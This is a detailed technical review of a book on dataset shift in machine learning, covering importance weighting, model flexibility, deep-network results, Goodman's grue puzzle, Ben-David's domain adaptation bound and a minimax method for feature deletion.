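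Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from the most lenient judges to an imaginary one who releases everybody. They use the result to correct a linear risk score, and adjust its inputs to remove a racial disparity. The corrected score's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than that of a conventional score based only on released defendants. The extrapolation assumes that the trend among lenient judges continues to the point where nobody is detained, which nobody can confirm from actual judges' records.

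## Does a flexible enough model make covariate shift harmless?

The weighting methods in part III are remedies for misspecified models. In chapter 1, Storkey suggests fixing the model instead. A model that gets p(y|x) right at every input makes the right predictions however the mix of inputs changes. The book's contributors mostly agree on the mathematics, and their central disagreement is about whether anyone has such a model in practice.

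### Storkey's case against weighting

Storkey considers a straight line fitted to a curve, as in the cubic example from chapter 6, where weighting improves the fit near the test inputs and worsens it elsewhere. He argues that the weighted fit uses a different model, one that is linear near the test inputs and unspecified elsewhere.

One could also fit a chain of short lines, each covering part of the range. The chain fits both the training and test data well without weights, but only one of the lines matters for the test predictions, so fitting the others is wasted effort. Storkey concludes that weighting has a computational benefit, because it makes a simpler model good enough, but that it doesn't correct any modeling error. He makes an exception for cases where other, poorly understood sources have contaminated the training data and the form of the relation is well understood only for the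 test data. There, he thinks it is probably sound to concentrate on the test region.

Near the test inputs, the chain is about as noisy as the weighted line, since both rely on the same nearby points. But his argument leaves out how to choose the length of the chain's lines. Ordinary cross-validation chooses that length to suit the training inputs.

Storkey uses Gaussian processes as an example of a truly conditional model. A Gaussian process gives a joint probability distribution for the outputs at any set of inputs. If we add an input whose output we don't know, we have to average over its possible outputs, and this leaves all the other predictions unchanged. This property, called Kolmogorov consistency, means that unlabeled test inputs can't change the predictions of a Gaussian process. Giving a labeled point less weight would only make the predictions less certain.

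The support vector machine lacks this property if we read it as a probability model. It penalizes each training point by max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is 1 or −1 and f(x) is the classifier's score. To convert the penalty into a probability, we can start with the exponential of its negative. At a score of 0, each label gets 0.37, for a total of 0.74. At a score of 1, the labels get 1 and 0.14, for a total of 1.14. Probabilities must add up to 1, so we divide by these totals. To keep the machine's objective the same, we must also multiply the prior over classifiers by the total at each training input. The implied prior therefore depends on where the inputs are. Adding an input without a label multiplies the probability of a classifier that scores 1 there, relative to one that scores 0, by about 1.5.

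This contrast matters less in practice than it may seem. Ordinary support vector training has no term for unlabeled points, so adding them wouldn't move the boundary. Kolmogorov consistency doesn't make a Gaussian process accurate. The kernel width usually has to come from the training data, and if the true function is smooth around the training inputs but wiggly around the test inputs, that width will be wrong for the test inputs.

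### A checkerboard and a curve

Hein tests this in chapter 3 with data spread over four squares. Every point in a square has the same label, so the best possible error is zero. Only the share of points in each square changes between training and test.

| Square | Label | Share of training data | Share of test data | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | + | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| Upper right | − | 10% | 10% | 1 |
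| Lower left | − | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Lower right | + | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

Hein trained two support vector machines on 200 points and averaged the results over 20 runs. With a linear kernel, which allows only a straight boundary, the error was 28.8% on the training distribution and 72.4% on the test distribution. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows almost any boundary, the error rose only from 5.3% to 7.9%.

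The linear classifier does worse than guessing because a vertical line down the middle that gets both lower squares right gets both upper squares wrong. The upper squares hold 20% of the training data but 80% of the test data. Exchanging the line's labels would reduce its test error to 20%. Weighting should therefore help the linear classifier a great deal, though Hein doesn't report a weighted fit.

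The Gaussian-kernel classifier can fit each region separately, so it can get the lower squares right and still get the upper ones right. Hein explains this using Bayes consistency, which means that a method approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. Under covariate shift, such a method also approaches the lowest possible error on the test distribution, as long as every kind of case has some chance of entering the training data. With unlimited data, weighting makes no difference to its error.

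With 200 points, the flexible classifier's error still rose by half. On average, only about 20 of its training points came from the upper left square, which supplies 70% of the test data. The example also favors flexible models, because it has two inputs, no noise and training data in every square.

Hansen reaches a similar conclusion in chapter 4 with a Bayesian argument. He divides a model's parameters into those that affect only p(y|x), those that affect only p(x), and those that affect both. If no parameter affects both, unlabeled inputs are useless for prediction, as in Storkey's Gaussian process. If some parameters affect both and the model is correct, the unlabeled inputs should count as fully as the labeled data. If the model is misspecified, however, the parameter values that best describe the inputs may predict the labels badly. Unlabeled examples usually far outnumber labeled ones,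 so they can shift the parameters toward values that make predictions worse. Hansen thinks this explains why earlier researchers found that giving unlabeled examples less weight often helps.

His simulation shows how shift affects a model that is too simple. The true relation is sin(x)/x plus noise, and the model is a straight line. The 1,000 old training points have inputs with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 3. Ten new labeled points come from the test distribution, whose inputs have standard deviation 1 and a mean of 3 in one version of the simulation and 4.5 in the other.

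The best-fitting line changes with the inputs even though the true curve stays the same. Calculated from Hansen's set-up, the line is about 0.46 − 0.06x for the old inputs, 0.97 − 0.28x for new inputs centered on 3, and 0.04 − 0.04x for new inputs centered on 4.5. Someone who believed in the linear model would conclude that the relation between x and y had changed. Hansen describes this as covariate shift in the true model and dataset shift for the linear one.

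Hansen compares two priors for the new line. The conventional prior pulls the slope and intercept toward zero and ignores the old data. The "drift" prior pulls them toward the line fitted to the old data. Over 50 runs, the drift prior did consistently better when the new inputs were centered on 3, sometimes by a wide margin. When they were centered on 4.5, the conventional prior did as well or better. Hansen concludes that outdated data can help if the shift is limited. The second result may also have arisen because the best slope and intercept there are both almost zero, so the conventional prior happens to pull the line almost exactly where it should go. With a different curve, the old data might have stayed useful under a larger shift.

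### Three answers in chapter 11

In his closing comments, Shimodaira accepts Storkey's premise. He had himself proved that covariate shift should be ignored when the model is correct, and he agrees that a more complicated model would in principle solve the problem. But he had since moved to molecular evolution, where researchers infer family trees of species from DNA. Their models kept getting more elaborate, but the DNA data grew faster, so there was always enough data to show clearly that the models were wrong. He adds that model-free methods aren't always attractive either, because practitioners often want parameters they can interpret.

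Sugiyama argues that even someone who ends up with a good model needs weights to find it. A model that is too complex has high variance, so the model should be only as complex as necessary. Finding it requires estimating the error of several candidates, including the ones that are too simple, in order to rule them out. Under covariate shift, the usual estimates are biased for exactly those overly simple candidates. This argument addresses a step left open in Storkey's example, where someone had to choose the length of the short lines. Sugiyama's extrapolation experiment, described earlier, also supports it, since the test error was more than four times as high when ordinary cross-validation was used to make the choice.

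Gretton reports from experience. With plenty of data and careful cross-validation, he and his colleagues found fairly small differences between weighted and unweighted training, and weighting wasn't always better. He sees larger benefits when people deliberately choose a model simpler than cross-validation would suggest. They may want to interpret it, or they may have too few examples and too many inputs to choose a complex model reliably. This is why linear classifiers are so popular in brain imaging studies, he says. (Ben-David, in the same chapter, warns that flexible models overfit finite samples.)

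These three answers are compatible. The small differences Gretton reports are what Storkey would expect when cross-validation has picked a flexible enough model. Shimodaira and Sugiyama describe cases where such a model is unavailable or hard to find. Storkey is right about the ideal case, but he separates computational and modeling benefits too sharply. Choosing the model is part of modeling, and covariate shift often causes harm at that step.

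Later theory has confirmed both sides. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proved that, for a large class of problems with a correct model, no method can beat ordinary unweighted fitting on the training data by more than a constant factor. It also proved that weighted fitting is optimal in the same sense under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, if the importance weights are bounded.

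Even with a correct model, the shift isn't free. The error of the unweighted fit shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_te I_tr⁻¹) / n.

Here I_tr measures how much information a training example gives about the parameters, and I_te is the same quantity for test examples. Without shift, the trace is the number of parameters. For a noisy version of Hein's checkerboard and a model that stores one probability for each square, the trace is the sum of the four importance weights, 7 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 8.5, compared with 4 without shift. The shift roughly doubles the error, and no weighting scheme can reduce it much, so only more data from the upper left square would help.

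Most models are somewhere between correct and useless, so the amount of weighting is a matter of judgment. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) starts from Shimodaira's idea of raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. It criticizes the practice of choosing a single power and then ignoring the uncertainty about that choice, and proposes averaging over models instead.

### Importance weights in deep networks

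Deep neural networks seem to be the flexible models that Storkey had in mind. They are often overparameterized, with more parameters than training examples, and can fit the training data exactly. A model that makes no training errors doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others, so it's not obvious what importance weights could change.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with photographs of cats and dogs, 5,000 of each. They trained a network with 17 different weightings, from counting each cat 256 times as much as a dog to the reverse. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the weights and the number of images called dogs had no clear relation.

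The networks also largely agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison slightly favors the weighted models, because each of their answers was a majority vote over nine starting points. Still, it suggests that a huge change in the weights affected the labels little more than a change in the random starting point did.

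Some of their other results are more useful to practitioners:

- Dropping examples from one class did change the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo the change.
- L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights. So did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
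- The effect could take a long time to fade. When they adapted the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the more extreme weightings needed over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually train it for three or four.

The last result means that weights can still matter in practice, because people often stop training early. But their effect then depends on the stopping time or the strength of the regularization, neither of which has any obvious connection with the shift, and Byrd and Lipton call this the wrong abstraction.

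Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained why the effect fades. Suppose a classifier already gets every training example right. The usual loss for an example with margin m is then roughly exp(−sm), where s is the overall scale of the classifier's scores. Training can always lower the loss further by increasing s, so s keeps growing. Giving the example a weight w changes its loss to

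w exp(−sm) = exp(−(sm − ln w)).

The weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the example's score. For a weight of 256, the reduction is 5.5, which matters a lot when scores are around 10 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000. In the limit, a linear classifier settles on the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this more simply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* A weight of 3 is the same as including an example three times, and extra copies don't move the widest gap.

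Training can take many steps to get close to the limit. Xu and colleagues derive a bound for linear classifiers in which the remaining distance shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. They also show that the weights keep their effect if the model can't separate the classes. The linear classifier in the checkerboard example can't separate them, so the theory of deep networks is consistent with Hein's view of low-capacity models.

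Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, found the same result also holds for regression with squared error. If a model fits every training example exactly, every error is zero, so weighting the errors changes nothing. Many models can fit the data exactly, but gradient descent moves a linear model only in directions given by the training inputs, so it can reach only one exact fit from a given start. The result covers methods that change the weights during training, as long as the weights settle at positive values, and very wide networks with small learning rates, which behave almost like linear models. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse.

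Wang and colleagues nevertheless found a way to make the weights matter. They replace the loss's exponential tail, which they identify as the problem, with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/(sm). Increasing s then shrinks every example's loss by the same factor, so an example with a weight of 100 always counts 100 times as much as another with the same margin. This is consistent with the result for squared error. The weights have no effect there because an exact fit makes every example's loss zero, whereas the new loss always stays above zero.

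They tested the new loss on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair. They trained the networks to zero training error. When both losses used weights, the new one beat the standard one by as much as 9 percentage points. But the best weights were no longer the density ratio. For a linear classifier with one class τ times as common as the other, their theory gives a weight of about τ³ for the rarer class, instead of the usual τ. In the main experiments, they raised the weights to the highest power that kept training stable, so the method adds a setting to tune. Early stopping removed much of the standard loss's disadvantage on the face data.

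### What these results say about covariate shift

Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, which corrects for label shift. Label shift can change the best classifier, so a network may get the wrong answer if the weights have no effect on it. This isn't a problem under covariate shift if the network has found the best classifier, because that classifier stays the same.

Byrd and Lipton saw part of this objection. A photograph of a cat shows a cat however common cats are, so perhaps the weights had no reason to matter. They therefore flipped 5% of the training labels at random. A model that had learned the true probabilities would now give every cat-like image a 5% chance of being labeled "dog". With dogs weighted more than 19 times as heavily as cats, such a model would call every image a dog. The weights still had little effect, because the network had memorized the wrong labels instead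 of learning the probabilities.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same fading effect for class weights. It also tested covariate shift and found little difference between weighted and unweighted networks, though its authors doubted that their dataset suited the question. There is still little direct evidence on covariate shift in deep networks.

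The most relevant recent work combines weighting with a learned representation, which is a shorter description of the input, computed by a network. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) learns the representation, estimates the density ratio there, and then fits a weighted predictor. In the earlier example with ten shifted inputs, about 6,200 training points were worth one test point. If only one of those inputs affected the output, weighting by it alone would reduce that number to 2.4. Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants tested. It depends on the representation keeping everything relevant to the output, because the weights don't correct for a shift in anything the representation discards.

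Weighting is also common in the training of large language models. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls the weighting of domains (broad sources or types of text) critically important. Developers often find these weights by experimenting with small models, and they aim to improve general performance rather than performance on a particular test distribution. The weights probably matter because no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so it has to trade some errors against others. In fine-tuning, where developers adapt a finished model to a narrower task, *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that weighting selected examples helped only when the weight calculation accounted for the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. These results show that weights can affect large models, but they don't test whether density ratios correct covariate shift.

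### Fitting the data and knowing the relation

Storkey's argument requires the model to be right about p(y|x) at the test inputs, which an exact fit to the training data does not guarantee. Wang and colleagues showed this with photographs of faces, which they divided into four groups by hair color and sex. The smallest group had only 33 training images and the largest had 1,446, but in the test set all four groups were the same size. Hair color is visible in a photograph, so p(y|x) should have stayed about the same, which makes this close to covariate shift. Every network classified all the training images correctly, including those 33. Yet test accuracy varied with the loss and the weights, so the networks had learned different relations between x and y.

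Covariate shift seems to harm larger models less. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) analyzed a simple kind of network in which only the last layer is trained. Among overparameterized models, the larger ones had a smaller difference between their errors on shifted and unshifted test data, though the difference didn't disappear.

Neither flexibility nor weighting can help where there are no training data. Suppose Hein's training data had left out the upper left square. A Gaussian-kernel classifier could separate the other three squares perfectly, but it would have no evidence about 70% of the test data. It could label the missing square either way without making a training error.

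A small model that happens to be correct can extrapolate better than a flexible one. If the true relation is a straight line and the model is a straight line, training data with inputs between 0 and 1 are enough to predict the output at 5. This is why the 2023 result for correct models doesn't need bounded importance weights. A deep network flexible enough to represent that line is also correct, in the sense that its model family contains the true relation. But unlike the straight-line model, it can also represent countless curves that follow the line between 0 and 1 and leave it before 5, and the training data can't distinguish these curves from the line.

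A Gaussian process with a standard kernel makes it easier than most flexible models do to see where training data is lacking. Far from the training data, its predictions return to the prior and its uncertainty grows. The growing uncertainty warns the user, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

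## What must be assumed before learning carries over

When many rules fit the training data but disagree about the test inputs, we need something other than the data to choose between them. Three chapters suggest what that could be. Corfield relies on background knowledge about the subject matter. Ben-David's guarantee is useful only if some available classifier does well on both the training and the test data. Globerson and his coauthors assume a limit on how far an opponent can alter each input.

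### Grue emeralds

*Projection and Projectability*, the book's second chapter, by Corfield, connects dataset shift with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. The same evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue," but emeralds first observed after t would be green under the first claim and blue under the second. No stone changes color in the puzzle, though readers often think one does.

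In the book's terms, the date of first observation is the input and the color is the output. All the training inputs fall before t and the test inputs fall after it. The green rule and the grue rule both fit the training data perfectly but disagree about every test case. Whichever rule is true holds in both training and test, so this is covariate shift. Corfield points out that all learning involves covariate shift if we count the time and place of observation among the inputs.

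Which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary. The green rule seems simpler to us because the definition of grue mentions a date. Goodman introduces a second invented word, "bleen," for things that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find green more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise." A learning algorithm that prefers simple models has the same problem, because it measures simplicity in terms of the features its designers gave it.

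Goodman answered that words like "green" are "entrenched," meaning that people have used them in many successful predictions. Corfield accepts that our vocabulary stores a lot of knowledge, but he doesn't think entrenchment fully answers the question. Predictions that use invented words are sometimes safe. For example, if an "emeraphire" is an emerald when someone observes it before t and a sapphire otherwise, we can safely predict that all emeraphires are grue. Familiar words can also lead to bad predictions, since someone who has seen only green leaves from May to July shouldn't expect green leaves in November. We trust that all emeralds are green because we know some mineralogy and optics, and nothing in either connects a stone's color with the date when someone first looks at it.

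Philosophers describe some of this knowledge in terms of natural kinds, categories whose members must share certain properties. Corfield imagines meeting an unfamiliar animal in an African rainforest. If it is suckling its young, he can infer a great deal about its anatomy and genes from that one observation. But if the first 20 animals of this species all have a bald patch, he will suspect a local skin disease. The number of cases matters less than what could have caused the pattern. Similarly, he could easily add a copper coin to a pocket full of silver ones, but he can't make a blue emerald. He has more confidence in a classifier that uses the causes of what it predicts, because it should still work when the other variables change.

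The knowledge doesn't have to be about physical causes. A polynomial is a product of factors, one for each of its zeros. The mathematician Leonhard Euler guessed that the same holds for (sin x)/x, which is zero at π, 2π, 3π and so on, and at their negatives:

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

(The chapter prints the factors without the squares on x and π.) The coefficient of x² is −1/6 on the left and −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π² on the right, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, which is correct. The function (tan x)/x has the same zeros, but the same reasoning would make this sum −π²/3, a negative number. The method fails here because the tangent becomes infinite at some points, a problem that no number of successful examples with polynomials would have revealed.

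Machine learning researchers build background knowledge into their algorithms, and Corfield lists several examples. Points in the same cluster probably have the same label, as Hein's method in chapter 3 assumes. A digit remains the same digit after a small rotation. A word between "a" and "required by" is probably a noun, in medical journals as well as in financial news. Corfield suspects that Bayesians have been less inventive here than their rivals, though he sees little evidence that these ideas can't be expressed as probabilities. He explains where confidence in a prediction comes from, but not how large the error could be if the background knowledge is only roughly right.

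### The differences that classifiers can detect

In chapter 5 of the book, Shai Ben-David looks for a limit on that error. His learner has labeled training data and unlabeled test data. A "conservative" learner chooses its classifier from the training data alone and uses the test inputs only to judge how well the classifier will do. An "adaptive" learner also uses the test inputs to choose the classifier, as the weighting methods do. Ben-David's main theorem is about conservative learners.

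Under covariate shift, a classifier's error can rise only because the test data contain more of the inputs on which it does badly. The error therefore can't rise by more than the largest difference between the training and test probabilities of any set of inputs. In the email example from the first section, 40% of the old emails and 70% of the new ones have a link, so this difference is 30 percentage points. The filter that flags every email with a link misclassified 14% of the old mail, so it could misclassify at most 44% of the new mail, and it actually misclassified 17%.

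With continuous inputs, nobody can reliably estimate the largest difference over all possible sets. For any statistical test and any sample size, there is a distribution that is far from uniform but whose samples the test can't tell from uniform ones. Ben-David therefore considers only the sets in some limited collection 𝒜:

d_𝒜(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where "sup" means the largest value over all sets A in 𝒜.

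The number of samples needed depends on the collection's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of points from which its sets can pick out every possible subset. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. They can pick out any subset of two points, but with three points they can't pick out the outer two without the middle one. For a collection with VC dimension v and m inputs from each distribution, the chance that the estimated distance is off by ε or more is below

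4(2m)^v e^(−mε²/4).

With intervals and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 2%.

Another way to find the distance is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, much as chapter 9 does to get its weights. If e is the lowest error such a classifier can achieve on an equal mixture of the two, the distance is 2(1 − 2e). In the email example, the best rule guesses "new" for emails with a link and "old" for the rest. It misclassifies 40% of the old mail and 30% of the new, so e is 0.35 and the distance is 0.6. Definition 5.7 omits the leading 2, so it gives half the distance in definition 5.2, although Ben-David calls the two definitions equivalent.

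### The theorem and its proof

Let H be the class of classifiers the learner can choose from. Any two of them disagree on some set of inputs, and Δ(H) is the collection of all these sets. For example, if each classifier outputs 1 above some threshold on a line and 0 below it, two classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds.

The theorem also depends on how well a single classifier can do on both tasks:

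λ = min [Er_tr(h) + Er_te(h)], over all h in H,

where Er_tr and Er_te are the error rates on the training and test distributions. Theorem 5.10 is that every classifier h in H satisfies

|Er_te(h) − Er_tr(h)| ≤ λ + ½ d_Δ(H)(p_tr, p_te).

To prove it, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error, and let λ_tr and λ_te be its two errors, which add up to λ.

1. When h is wrong about a test case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So Er_te(h) ≤ λ_te + P_te(h ≠ h*).
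2. The inputs on which h and h* disagree form a set in Δ(H), so the probability of this set can differ between training and test by at most half the distance. So P_te(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_tr(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_Δ(H).
3. There are only two labels, so whenever h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong. So P_tr(h ≠ h*) ≤ Er_tr(h) + λ_tr.

Together these give Er_te(h) ≤ Er_tr(h) + λ + ½ d_Δ(H). Exchanging training and test gives the same limit in the other direction.

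The proof doesn't require p(y|x) to stay the same, so the theorem covers every kind of dataset shift, but its limit is looser. In the email example, if H contains the four possible rules that use only the link, the best joint rule is to flag emails with a link, so λ is 0.14 + 0.17 = 0.31. The theorem then limits that filter's error on the new mail to 0.14 + 0.31 + 0.30 = 75%, compared with 44% from the argument that assumes covariate shift.

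Definition 5.9 in the book mistakenly includes the test error twice, which would make λ twice the lowest test error. The proof uses the correct version, with one training error and one test error. Lecturers should fix the misprint because the theorem is false under the printed definition, as Ben-David's example 5.8 shows.

### A perfect classifier that is always wrong

In example 5.8, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, labeled 1 if the hundredth decimal digit is odd and 0 if it is even. (The book omits the words "is odd," but a similar example a few pages earlier implies them.) The training inputs are drawn uniformly from the numbers labeled 1, and the test inputs from those labeled 0. The learner can use only thresholds.

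Both tasks have the same labeling rule, so this is covariate shift. Every training label is 1 and every test label is 0, so a classifier that always answers 1 makes no training errors but is always wrong at test. The unlabeled test inputs don't reveal this failure, because numbers with odd and even hundredth digits alternate in stretches of length 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so every interval has almost exactly the same probability in training and test. Ben-David gives the distance as 0, though strictly it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to detect with any sample.

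The theorem still holds, because λ is 1. A classifier that predicts 1 on a fraction q of the interval misclassifies a fraction 1 − q of the training data and q of the test data, and these errors add up to 1 for any q. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%, which is correct but useless. Under the printed definition, λ would be 0, because a classifier that always predicts 0 makes no test errors. The theorem would then falsely imply that the classifier that always predicts 1 has a test error of almost zero.

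Now suppose that all the test labels were 1 instead. Always answering 1 would be perfect, and λ would be 0 rather than 1. The learner would see the same training data and unlabeled test inputs in both cases, so nobody can estimate λ without test labels.

This undercuts Ben-David's suggestion in the chapter that the bound's most significant merit may be that a learner can reliably estimate it from the available data and get a guaranteed limit on the test error. The learner can estimate the training error and the distance this way, but not λ. He also says that the bound is only relative to the errors of the best joint classifier, which is more accurate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) make this clearer in *A theory of learning from different domains*, where they point out that anyone with enough labeled test data to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a classifier from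 elsewhere. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) does bound a similar term, but only if the same inputs can occur in training and test, which is not the case in example 5.8.

The rest of the bound can still be useful when there is good reason to think that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then tested them on clothing reviews. They treated λ as negligible for this task, since one list of positive and negative words should work for every product. They had too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, but classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing. They also estimated from their theory that, at a distance similar to those in the experiment, a learner with more than about 3,130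 labeled clothing reviews should ignore the other reviews, however many there are.

Ben-David also suggests reducing the distance with a projection that makes training and test inputs look alike while keeping the training labels predictable. The word contexts in Corfield's example are features of this kind. Reliable learning also requires a small λ, since example 5.8 meets both conditions without any new features, but Ben-David's summary treats the two conditions as enough. Corfield's version helps here by also requiring that inputs with the same new features have similar label probabilities. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), later designers of adaptation methods often neglected λ as insignificant.

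### Does covariate shift assume anything?

In his closing comment in chapter 11, Ben-David calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts how labels can depend on inputs. In most realistic problems, the same input is unlikely to occur in both the training and the test sample. If no input occurs in both, some function will fit the training labels and any possible test labels, so assuming that one function produced them all doesn't limit what the test labels could be. For similar reasons, he considers universal kernels, which kernel mean matching uses, irrelevant to learning from finite data.

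A fair reply is that every weighting method in the book also restricts the model class. Kanamori and Shimodaira fit lines and quadratics, and the finite-sample argument for kernel mean matching requires the expected loss to vary smoothly with the input. Ben-David agrees that covariate shift is a meaningful assumption when combined with such a restriction, for example if a linear function approximates the labels well. But some classifier in the class must also be roughly right in both training and test, which is what a small λ means. Restricting the class alone isn't enough, since the learner in example 5.8 can choose only thresholds and still fails.

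His charge is also too strong when someone knows the importance weights. Suppose that in example 5.8 a tenth of the training inputs and a tenth of the test inputs come from the whole interval. Then 5% of the training labels and 95% of the test labels are 0. The importance weight is 19 for inputs with label 0 and 1/19 for the others. A researcher who knew these weights would calculate a weighted error of 0.05 × 19 = 95% for always answering 1, and would switch to always answering 0. But if the researcher had to estimate the weights from the two samples, they would see no difference between the samples, give every example a weight of about 1, and end up with a classifier that is wrong 95% of the time.

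Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general result about three assumptions: similar input distributions, a small λ, and covariate shift. If either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions don't guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks test labels. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where weighting greatly improves results on one and badly damages them on the other.

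Later theory has kept λ. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an error of the order of λ is unavoidable without test labels, even for a learner that may refuse to answer when the test inputs look too different. The distance has been less practical. All known algorithms for computing it take exponential time even for simple classes, so the 2023 paper uses faster checks instead. Later work also clarifies the limits of Ben-David's doubts about adaptive learners. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, shows that copying the label of the nearest training example works under covariate shift if training inputs are common enough wherever test inputs are, and if labels rarely change in densely populated regions. Example 5.8 fails the second condition because its labels change every 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Ben-David and Urner,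 in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also proved that unlabeled test data can reduce the number of labeled examples needed, though the total number of examples may still have to grow with the number of possible inputs.

### Knowing which shifts are possible

Storkey writes in chapter 11 that the problem is "knowing precisely what shifts are possible." Almost the only evidence about how the training and test data correspond is their inputs, and different shifts can produce the same inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a precise version of this, that no single method can estimate a classifier's test accuracy correctly under both covariate shift and label shift.

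The email example shows why. Suppose all the developers know about the new emails is that 70% have a link. Under covariate shift, 59% of the new mail is spam, and a filter that flags every email as spam is wrong 41% of the time. Under prior probability shift, the share of emails with a link stays at 84% for spam and 13% for legitimate mail, so about 80% of the new mail must be spam and the same filter is wrong about 20% of the time. The old labeled mail and the new unlabeled mail are the same in both cases.

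Storkey suggests two sources of further evidence. One is a small set of labels from the setting where the model will be used, and he thinks "only the most foolhardy practitioner" would go without any. In example 5.8, five labeled test cases would all contradict the classifier, which would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of happening if its true error rate were 50% or less. The other source is data from several earlier settings, which can show what sort of shift tends to occur between them. This helps only if the next shift resembles the earlier ones, which Storkey thinks will often be a fair assumption.

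### An opponent who deletes features

*An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift and a Minimax Approach* (Globerson et al., chapter 10) specifies the possible shifts in advance. It assumes an opponent who sees the classifier and then deletes K features from each input by setting them to zero. This could represent a spammer dropping telltale words or a camera with dead pixels. Despite the chapter's title, this is closer to Storkey's domain shift than to covariate shift, because the label still belongs to the original input but the recorded input has changed. Spam without its telltale words may look like ordinary mail, so p(y|x) changes too.

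Their starting point is the linear support vector machine, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, w·x. The margin is this score times the label, y w·x. With the penalty described in the previous section, the standard method minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ]₊,

where [z]₊ means max(0, z), so a margin of 1 or more adds no loss. Globerson and his coauthors replace each example's loss with the worst loss that the opponent can cause:

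min_w ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max_αᵢ [1 − yᵢ w·(xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ))]₊.

Here αᵢ has a 1 for each of the K features the opponent deletes from example i and a 0 for every other feature, and ∘ means feature-by-feature multiplication. This is a minimax problem because the learner minimizes a loss that the opponent maximizes.

The opponent's best move is to delete the K features that contribute most to the margin. Suppose five words contribute 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 to a spam message's margin, for a total of 1.7. If K is 1, the opponent deletes the word that contributes 0.9. The margin falls to 0.8 and the loss rises from 0 to 0.2. Five words contributing 0.34 each would also give a margin of 1.7, but deleting one would leave 1.36, and the loss would stay at 0. Training therefore favors classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

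The problem is convex. For small datasets, Globerson and his coauthors turn it into an ordinary quadratic program by rewriting the opponent's maximization as a minimization. The sum of the K largest contributions equals the smallest possible value of Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ, where z is a cutoff and vⱼ is at least the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. For the five words with K = 2, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is the sum of 0.9 and 0.4. But the quadratic program needs a separate vⱼ for every feature of every example. With 4,000 training emails and a vocabulary of 206,908 words, the spam data would need more than 800 million variables. For these data, the researchers instead approximate the loss from below with flat surfaces, adding one at each step.

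Accuracy on the 7,500 test emails rose from 77.2% to 86.6%, which cut mistakes from about 1,700 to about 1,000. The AUC rose from 0.900 to 0.940. The researchers chose K = 14 using a separate tuning dataset. The method helped with a natural difference between inboxes, even though nobody had removed the 14 most useful words from each message.

They also trained classifiers to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using only 50 images of each digit, and deleted random pixels from the test images. As they deleted more pixels, the error rose more slowly with their method than with the standard one. When they deleted 50 pixels from images of 4 and 7, performance improved as K rose to 25. Random deletions do less damage than deletions chosen by an opponent, so the best K can be smaller than the number of missing pixels. But they chose K using labeled images with the same deletions as the test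 images. Someone without such examples would have to guess K, because they couldn't tell from undamaged images how much protection the classifier will need.

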